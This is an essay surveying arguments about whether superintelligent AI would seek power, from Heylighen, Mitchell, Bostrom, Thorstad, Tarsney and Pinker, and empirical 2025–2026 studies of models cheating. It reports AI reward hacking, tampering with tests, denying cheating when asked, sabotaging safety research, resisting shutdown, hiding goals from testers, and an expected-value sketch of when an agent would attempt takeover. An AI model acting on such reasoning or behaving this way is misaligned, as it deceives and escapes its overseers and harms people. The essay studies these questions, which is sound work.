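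Heylighen starts with the number of possibilities a problem can involve. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer to a question, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, allows 10<sup>2000</sup> possibilities, and ordinary life has no fixed list of moves at all. He uses the name "frame problem" for the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter.

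Animals avoid the problem by ignoring nearly everything. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out what the berry might do to it, and a bat's echolocation picks out insects and obstacles from empty air. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they reject bad options before natural selection eliminates the animal. He includes human feelings, habits and social norms among them. These often conflict, which he considers an advantage because a person with many concerns is less likely to take any one to an extreme.

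Heylighen argues that language models learn what is relevant from human writing. A model repeatedly picks a plausible next word instead of listing and scoring all 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers. Which words are plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote its training text as well as on their knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "evil" than with "a type of motor sport". A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will suggest wire and machinery. Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero, except perhaps if its training text included material about Bostrom.

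A developer could instead force a machine to judge every step by how many paperclips it would produce. Heylighen thinks this would bring back the frame problem, because the machine would have to consider everything that might interfere with production, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It could replace wood with metal to keep out the termites, but then it would have to consider rust, and switching to concrete would add concrete rot to the list. He concludes that the machine would never get through the list, let alone exterminate humanity.

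This is a good argument against a machine that finds the best possible plan, but a dangerous machine would need only a good enough one. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. AlphaGo learned from experience which moves were promising and explored those further. A paperclip maker could learn in the same way which kinds of plan tend to produce paperclips. Great harm doesn't require a master list of obstacles either, since sailors and the animals they brought with them wiped out the dodo without one.

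Heylighen could reply that AlphaGo's sense of a promising move is itself a value, and he would be right by his own definition, which counts any systematic preference. But then his argument shows only that an intelligent system needs values that help with whatever it is trying to do. AlphaGo's values have nothing to do with human welfare. Similarly, the selectors of the bat in Heylighen's own example make moths extremely relevant, but to the moths' detriment. Yudkowsky and Soares touch on the same distinction in the dialogue between birds in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One bird thinks that love and friendship might well arise in other evolved species, but is less optimistic about a machine that such a species built by accident.

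That comparison leaves out the part of Heylighen's argument that is harder to answer. Unlike the birds' machine, language models learn from their makers' writing. They have absorbed human values along with human knowledge, and the two might be difficult to separate. This is evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that cares only about paperclips is probably harder to make from human text than one with a mix of recognisably human concerns. It does not refute the weak form, which is only that a paperclip maker is possible.

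A mix of human concerns does not amount to good character. Heylighen says that published texts are unlikely to contain criminal plans, but they include many crime novels, military histories and trial transcripts. A model that predicts text well has to be able to continue a murderer's words as well as a priest's, and which of them it sounds like depends on the context and on later training. Heylighen describes an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material with which to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails, meaning training to refuse unethical requests and methods, to prevent anything so obvious. But he says elsewhere that every step a model takes has to be ethically plausible, and if that were true, the guardrails would have little to prevent.

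Heylighen's account also fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, better than later ones. Text prediction rewards plausibility. When developers then train the model to get programs working or finish long tasks, they reward success, even if it comes through an implausible or slightly shabby step. Heylighen accepts that pressure to maximise one measure encourages reward hacking and sees this as a reason to apply little of it, but companies that want more capable agents have a reason to apply more. Tests of the models' behaviour are needed to find out how far human values survive this training, and whether the models lack any drive to preserve themselves, as he separately claims.

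### Mitchell's doubt

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had reached a similar conclusion from psychology. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine, she says that most discussions of alignment imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense and has to be given a goal. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that intelligence could work this way. She says that human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, and she blames the idea of a "pure intelligence" for many failed predictions in the history of AI. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

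Language models partly support this view, since they acquired their abilities from human culture and nobody inserted a goal at the start. But Mitchell's conclusion also gives grounds for concern, because if developers can't simply insert goals, they can't simply insert good ones. MIRI now gives much the same reason for expecting things to go wrong. Learning from human culture doesn't guarantee good values either. Siblings with the same parents, school and language can turn out very differently, even though their brains have the same design.

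Evidence from human psychology also counts for less the more AI differs from people, and Mitchell thinks it differs a great deal. In an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she described AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and said that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof until an investigator found that he was watching for small movements in his questioners, who relaxed when he reached the right number. Similarly, a model that gives humane answers might have learned to care about people, or it might have learned to give the answers its questioners hoped to see.

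## Whether an indifferent system would bring about a catastrophe

A superintelligence that did not care about people would not necessarily harm them. Hardly anyone cares about the lichen on Antarctic mountains, but it is safe because nobody has a use for the rock it grows on. The planner in the land example starved people because it could earn points from their fields. Anyone who expects a catastrophe therefore has to show that a superintelligence would probably want something people depend on, and that nobody would stop it in time.

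### Means that suit almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that a system will show unless its designers deliberately counteract them. In 2012 Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

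Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that counts grains of sand may place no value on its own existence, but it will count more sand if it is still running next year. Bostrom allows exceptions to most of these. Software that can copy itself might not mind losing one copy, and an agent with good advisers might not need to be clever. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom says academics sometimes do something similar when they get tenure.)

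An indifferent system's demand for resources matters most here, because people need land, energy and materials too. Bostrom thinks a machine without rivals would still want more than it needs to keep itself running, even if it lacked the human motive of piling up wealth to impress others. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, and it would need to launch only one spacecraft that builds copies of itself to spread through much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for computers and defences.

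He applies the same reasoning to a machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. The benefit of each check soon becomes tiny, but the machine will continue if nothing else scores higher. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure of the count, and turning a city into inspection equipment would raise this to 99.99999 per cent. If success is worth 1, the gain is 0.0000009. A machine that gave the city no weight would go ahead, but one that valued it at even a millionth would leave it alone. When a goal is this easy to satisfy, a very small amount of care can protect people, which it could not do in the land example.

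Bostrom concludes that a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people for years because cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". He is mainly describing a machine with no serious rivals. If other machines have already taken the available resources, a new one may have nothing to gain by expanding. He also admits that nobody fully understands how several superintelligences would behave towards one another.

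### From wanting power to taking over

Power here means roughly the ability to bring about what one wants, which includes most of the items on Bostrom's list. Thorstad thinks the usual argument fails to distinguish three claims about power, each harder to establish than the last. The first is that power would help with many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

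Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. So showing that power would help an agent achieve a goal doesn't show that the agent will seek power.

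An indifferent superintelligence would have no such scruples, so this part of Thorstad's argument mostly concerns how likely anyone is to build one. But even an agent without scruples may not seek extreme power. A pickpocket may care nothing for his victims without wanting to overthrow the government. Thorstad observes that most people want some money, that far fewer would rob a bank for it, and that hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People know they would probably fail, but most also find the prospect unappealing.

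Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that people could lose power in several senses, many of which fall well short of an existential catastrophe. A retired couple who let their daughter manage their money have given up some power, and may be better off for it. But an indifferent system would have no reason to manage things for people's benefit, so the argument is more reassuring about systems that care about people to some extent.

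### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that seeking power helps to achieve most goals. The best-known attempt is by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and Thorstad explains it in detail. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, with later rewards counting for less. One state is "off", which the agent can never leave.

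Thorstad illustrates the result with an agent that can turn itself off or enter one of two rooms. Being off earns it 3 points at each step, the best places in the left-hand room earn 2, and the best places in the right-hand room earn 1, so the agent turns itself off. If the rewards were rearranged so that being off earned 1 and somewhere in the right-hand room earned 3, it would go right. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour the alternative. A room where the agent can do several things offers more options than being off, so in this sense most sets of rewards favour staying on.

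As a simplified example, suppose an agent can choose any one of ten states and stay there permanently. One state is "off", and the other nine involve doing something. If every ranking of the ten is equally likely, "off" comes first one time in ten, so nine in ten agents would prefer to stay on. This majority arises because more of the states involve staying on, and the argument doesn't need to assume that agents fear death.

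Thorstad objects that the result depends on how many harmless states there are. He imagines replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If 91 such states replace "off" and the other nine states remain, there are 100 in total. If every ranking is equally likely, a Dreamland state comes first 91 times in 100, so by the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

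If a defender of the theorem accepts this, then developers could deal with the danger by telling their machines about Dreamland, and nobody thinks it would be that easy. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would see 91 versions of counting sheep as much the same thing. Thorstad is sympathetic to this answer, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting. If 91 states can amount to one for the agent's purposes, we can't count states to find out how likely the agent is to avoid being off.

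The objection seems right about what counting can prove. There may still be good reason to expect machines to avoid being switched off, because the things a machine can do while running differ in ways that matter to its goal. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer can run a laboratory while it is on, but it gains nothing from having 91 ways to count sheep. This argument depends on the machine's particular goal, though, and doesn't need the theorem.

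Avoiding shutdown is also different from taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that they define power only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent could seek it to save the whales or to benefit humanity. An agent that wants to keep running has a reason to disempower people only if they might turn it off and it has no easier way to stop them.

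### Goals do not come from a lottery

Thorstad's more basic complaint is that nobody draws a machine's goals at random. Using himself as an example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements of the values would favour some crime. But his upbringing and character made some values much more likely than others, however many crimes are on the list, so the number of such rearrangements doesn't show that he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

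Thorstad argues that a superintelligence would not need anywhere near perfect training data or moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. This is a good reply to anyone who estimates the danger by counting possible goals. But a machine could reach that conclusion without being motivated by it, like Bensinger's genie, so Thorstad's argument also requires training to instil the right concern and give it enough weight. The examples of sweeteners and CoinRun suggest that training can miss its target in predictable ways, which is better evidence of danger than a count of possible goals.

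The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals but does not think seeking power is one of them. Thorstad reports that Gallow's results suggest superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering people might close off options, because the agent would then have fewer others to deal with. An agent that tends to keep its options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible.

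Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, quotes Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". Arepo goes further and suggests that the concept of instrumental convergence may be too unclear to have predicted anything about the real world. This is a fair criticism of much loose talk of "power", though less so of recent work that defines the term exactly, and it is a good reason to test models directly for convergent goals.

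### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by comparing what an agent can bring about in different situations. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, some with uncertain results, that end in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can produce every set of probabilities over the outcomes that it could produce in the other, and some additional ones. Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if all we knew about its goals was that it had some and acted rationally on them.

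An indifferent system is more likely than not to choose a situation that gives it more power over one that gives it less. With more power it can still achieve whatever it could have achieved with less, so it never has a reason to prefer less, and some goals give it a reason to prefer more. If the extra power lets it improve on its old prospects in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the system is almost certain to choose the extra power. Survival roughly counts as having more power in this sense, because a machine that survives has options that a destroyed one lacks, and it can still do nothing if that turns out to be best.

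Gallow had warned that one can define power in a way that makes it useful by definition, and the claim that power is useful is then easy to establish but uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his basic results are mathematically simple, but thinks they matter because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to get power. An agent that is certain to do better with more power will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

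Most real choices, however, close some possibilities and open others, and in those cases Tarsney's definition often doesn't determine which choice gives more power. He proves that no complete ranking would solve the problem. To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest takes the veto, because that guarantees it will be happy, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants just one outcome takes the boost, because that gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option is more attractive depends on how easy the agent is to please, and we don't know that.

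The uncertainty matters much less when an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With that much power, an agent can avoid an outcome it hates or bring about one it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict rather little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals are far from it and trying to get it is risky.

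Suppose complete success is worth 1 to such an agent, and a failed attempt, after which people destroy it, is worth 0. If its prospects without an attempt are worth *v* and an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the attempt has an expected value of *p*, so the agent should try when *p* is greater than *v*. An agent that already gets most of what it wants, with *v* at 0.95, would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success. A paperclip maker gets almost nothing from supplying stationers compared with what it would get from filling the universe with paperclips, so its *v* is close to zero, and it would try even with a slim chance of success unless it expected a better chance later.

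People who expect a catastrophe generally think that *p* would be high for a superintelligence. Others doubt that extra intelligence would bring that much power. Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that an article he wrote on diminishing returns to intelligence started his email exchange with Pinker. If the returns diminish quickly enough, a machine could be far cleverer than any person and still be unlikely to defeat all of humanity. Its chances would then depend largely on whether it could get people to help, as in the earlier example of a plot whose hardest step someone else could carry out.

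Several superintelligences with different goals might keep one another in check, and Tarsney's result would then predict less about each of them. But people would not necessarily be safe. In the nineteenth century, the European powers restrained one another quite effectively in Europe while they divided up Africa. People would be much safer if some of the rivals cared about them or needed something from them.

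One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so meek that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, each gains power partly by taking away the others' ability to interfere. An indifferent machine that wanted the land people live on would be in that position. Tarsney doesn't claim that such machines are likely. He leaves open whether future agents will have goals that make them uninterested in power, or goals good enough that their power would be harmless. But he says that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

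### The wish to dominate

Pinker thinks people who expect machines to seek power mistake a fact about humans for a fact about intelligence. He argues that human intelligence evolved alongside a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and he sees no reason to expect this desire in a machine engineers designed to solve problems. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quote him mocking the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Pinker still makes this argument, and Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces a November interview with him by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

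The same readers object that Pinker leaves out instrumental convergence. A surgeon may dislike hospital politics and still apply to run her department, because that is the only way to get her patients a second operating theatre. A machine could likewise seek control of a power station as a means to another goal, without enjoying control. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that one has to resist.

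This reply refutes the claim that a machine without an evolved love of dominance has no reason to seek power, but Pinker's point still matters. Someone who loves domination may pursue it even when it sets back their other goals, while a machine that seeks power only as a means should stop when seeking more would do its goal more harm than good. Such a machine would be easier to deter, and easier to satisfy if its goal was modest. The reply also depends on the machine having a long-term goal and planning towards it, and critics can fairly ask for evidence that the machines people build will do so.

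Language models complicate Pinker's argument in another way. They pick up human concerns, good and bad, from text written by people who evolved to care about status, and those concerns could include ambition. So we can no longer assume that a machine will lack a motive just because it didn't evolve.

### Testing and switching off

If a machine does have dangerous goals, Pinker expects people to discover them, because engineers test a system before they trust it with anything important. He thinks it absurd that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without checking how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers usually learn from failures, but that the first failure of a superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it.

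Civil aviation illustrates both sides' arguments. In 1954 two Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in the air within months of each other. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet fuselage in a tank of water until it split, and traced the fault to metal fatigue. Designers then built safer aircraft, which is the kind of process Pinker expects. But the manufacturer had tested a fuselage before the Comet entered service, and an earlier pressure test had happened to strengthen it, so it lasted much longer than the ones passengers flew in. The designers could still correct their mistake because the accidents killed dozens of people rather than everyone.

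People can correct a fault in time if they notice it, agree on a response and carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible. Pinker's confidence depends on faults showing up early, while they are still small, and doing their damage slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with bad goals to hide them until it could win, and then to act faster than people could respond.

Testing reduces *d* when a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. If a system gets through 1,000 trials without failing, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time, because a system that failed more often would get through all 1,000 less than one time in twenty. But this calculation is of little use if the system can tell a trial from a real opportunity, since it could then pass every trial and still fail in use.

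To bring about a catastrophe, an indifferent system would have to hide its goals very reliably. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing its goals during the year. If the chances are independent, the chance that none of them does so is less than 1 per cent. Copies of one model tend to think alike, so the real figure could be much higher, and somebody also has to recognise a slip as a warning and act on it. Still, weaker systems with bad goals would probably reveal them sometimes, and developers could learn from those cases before building anything stronger.

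If developers noticed a problem, the obvious response would be to switch the machine off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the usual reply, that a capable agent would resist because survival helps with almost any goal. He says this argument has to hold in the situations that matter, when the agent is about to cause an existential catastrophe. But such a catastrophe would also hinder many goals. An agent that wanted human approval, for instance, would lose everyone who could give it.

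He also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave its off-button alone, press it, or stop people from pressing it. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get by staying on will stop people from pressing the button, and an agent that prefers what it gets by being off will press it. One assumption is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself.

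Thorstad compares shutting down a machine with asking his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but its preferences can change once he has asked it to stop. A machine might likewise prefer to stay on in general, but prefer to be off if the right people asked. The example makes a willing shutdown easy to imagine, but a dog may refuse to drop something it wants more, and developers would want to know how the machine behaves when it has most to lose. Thorstad also thinks existing technical solutions make systems noticeably worse at their work, which would give competing companies a reason not to use them.

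### How much time there would be

MIRI doesn't expect AI to stay at roughly human level for long, because machines have often gone from weak to superhuman very quickly. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human play and was better than any person after three days. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that giving a machine ten times as much computing power can be mostly a matter of connecting more chips.

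Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact and a program can play itself millions of times in an afternoon, knowing for certain who won each game. A machine could not practise overthrowing governments this way, and its plan would depend on factories, shipments and people, which would limit how fast it could proceed. But the machine would not need to practise the whole plan if it could practise the parts, such as breaking into computers. Although MIRI expects little warning at the end, it also expects weaker AIs to have uneven abilities, so some may fail visibly before then.

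The AI 2027 scenario, which Pinker quotes at length, shows how people could miss a danger in plain view. For about three months the superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, which people take for progress because by then they believe the alignment problem is solved. It then releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

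The scenario assumes a great deal, including that the weapons infect nearly everyone without any laboratory noticing and that no other AI gives a warning. It is one possible story, and each added detail makes it less likely. According to Pinker, Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so even someone who takes the story very seriously can think that people will probably survive.

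*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a middle view. It argues that an AI with alien motives might still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, if developers both shape its motives and limit what it can do. They could then use its labour to make the next generation safer. This plan requires mistakes to stay survivable long enough for people and AIs to learn from them, but it doesn't require the first superintelligence to turn out safe without help.

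Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to try to reduce that risk. Gradual progress gives people more chances to find a fault, but they have to use those chances before they hand over control.

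## What current AI systems show

If AI advances gradually, researchers can look for the feared faults in weaker systems before anyone builds a stronger one. By the end of 2026 they had run many such experiments, and the results bear on two disagreements. The first is whether a machine that understands what people want will act on that understanding. Pinker and Loosemore expect that it will, whereas Bensinger describes a genie that understands but doesn't care. The second is whether machines will pursue their goals more single-mindedly as they become more capable. Many people who fear superintelligence expect this, but critics such as Heylighen doubt it.

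### Cheating when told not to

Reward hacking is a convenient test of the first disagreement, because it is usually obvious that the user didn't want it. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 per cent of its 123 runs. Ward comments that "nothing malfunctioned", because the models pursued the objective Palisade gave them.

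An order to beat an unbeatable opponent is odd, though, and a model could reasonably guess that the experimenters wanted to see what it would try. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which adapted the chess game and three other scenarios for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, addresses this problem partly by forbidding the cheating. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions told it not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7, but so did the still older Claude 3.5.

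In a larger experiment, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, all but one of the models cheated, for example by looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The second prompt told them to solve the challenge legitimately, and the third listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt.

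Pinker's side can cite the fall of about three-quarters. Perhaps many of the models hadn't recognised that the shortcut was forbidden, and complied once they were told. But the strictest prompt also included a threat of failure, so a model whose only goal was to pass would have had a reason to stop as well. And a model that reads a list of forbidden actions and then takes one probably hasn't misunderstood the request. At best it resembles the farm planner with a weight of 9, which counts people's interests, but too little to change what it does.

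Kouremetis also reports that four models cheated more when warned. Each model had only 23 runs under each prompt, so one or two extra cases of cheating could produce that result, and it may be due to chance.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials seem to count against the view that understanding leads to good conduct, since a model might deny cheating because it understood that its user would object. But a language model produces new text when it answers a question about its past conduct, and it may say what an honest assistant would normally say without checking whether it is true.

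How often models cheat also depends on the task and on what researchers count. NIST, the US standards agency, searched runs on 40 tasks from the security benchmark Cybench for answers that models had found online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model. By contrast, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an evaluation group, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. These figures can't be combined into a general rate of dishonesty, and researchers need to give models the same tasks to compare them.

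### Which models cheat least

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary jobs. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

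OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Newer models generally cheated less often than older ones from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5.

Hibbard and Pinker would expect this, because newer models are usually more capable and so should understand people better. But companies also change how they train their models, and Anthropic says it makes a significant effort to prevent reward hacking. The improvement within a company could therefore come from greater ability, changes in training, or both.

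Training seems a better explanation than ability for why some models respect what users want more than others do. Comparing companies gives a little evidence for this. Gray Swan's entries for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are dated one day apart, but Neon's rate was ten times as high. If ability alone explained this gap, Neon would have to be a much weaker model. Ability doesn't explain the chess results either, since o3 was more advanced than o1-preview and cheated more than twice as often. This favors the view that developers can teach a model to respect their intentions.

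It is less clear what GPT-6.2 Astra learned from the training. It may have a general concern for what its users want, or it may have learned to avoid the kinds of shortcut that developers look for. Either would produce a low score. If the model can tell it is being tested, the score is also weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

An average can also hide a consistent fault. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. Developers could probably find and correct the first model's fault, but that model might also cheat every time it met a similar situation in use. The scores are also uncertain, with Faisal reporting a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to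 AI developers.

### Agents that copy one another

Agents that behave well alone may not do so when working with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was still empty and agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

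Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The habit also lasted when Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

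Heylighen's account of language models fits these results quite well. When the record shows a teammate cheating, more cheating is a plausible continuation. People do something similar in offices where everyone pads their expenses. An agent determined to get its work accepted would have little reason to copy a cheat that had just failed, so the behavior looks more like imitation than the ruthless pursuit of a goal.

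People who fear superintelligence can argue that a low rate of cheating by agents working alone could give a false sense of security, because companies increasingly run agents in large groups, where one bad example could affect many of them.

### When bad conduct spreads to other tasks

Cheating would also be more serious if learning to cheat changed how a model behaved elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". It said, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, while the original model's answers almost never were.

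In another version of the training, the user asked for the flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, but the effect disappeared. The original training therefore seems to have taught the model something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* similarly tested whether a model that learns to cheat when little is at stake will also cheat on unfamiliar tasks where the harm could be serious. It introduced 8,993 varied tasks for training and measuring reward hacking and, as its title indicates, found that the cheating carried over.

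In these two studies, researchers gave models examples of bad conduct to copy. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026, Anthropic instead gave a large model extensive reward training on many of its real training tasks that had loopholes. The company wanted to see what might have happened if it had not worked to prevent and detect cheating. The model learned to cheat on its own, and Faisal reports that the habit later led to more serious misconduct.

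In earlier experiments, from November 2025, misconduct also increased rapidly in training runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it didn't. When researchers had the cheating models work on the code for the researchers' own project on preventing reward hacking, some of the models tried to sabotage it.

People who share MIRI's fears see Anthropic's result as an example of training producing tendencies that nobody chose. A company could reward a model for passing flawed tests and end up with a model that works against the company. Critics can answer that Anthropic got this result by leaving out protections it normally uses, and that a company aware of the problem can guard against it.

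The results are also evidence against one version of the paperclip story, in which a training error gives a machine one strange goal and leaves it otherwise unchanged. In these models, values seem to be connected much as they are in people, so changing one affects others. That supports Loosemore and Heylighen's picture of many connected concerns. These connections could help developers if training a model to be honest about small things makes it more honest about large ones. But they also mean a mistake in training for one task can damage a model's conduct in situations nobody thought to test.

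### Consistent preferences

The second disagreement is about whether capable models become more like optimisers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked many such questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

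They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average score *μ<sub>x</sub>* and some random variation *σ<sub>x</sub>*, and the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If one outcome averages 2, another averages 1 and both have a variation of 1, a model should prefer the first about 76 per cent of the time. The better such scores fit, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

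The fit improved with the size of the model. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that chose between each pair at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues found other signs of planning. Larger models tended to value a gamble at roughly the average of the values they placed on its possible results. They also valued situations likely to lead to good results, but this effect disappeared when the researchers made the stated chances unrealistic. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option that scored highest on their own preferences more than 60 per cent of the time.

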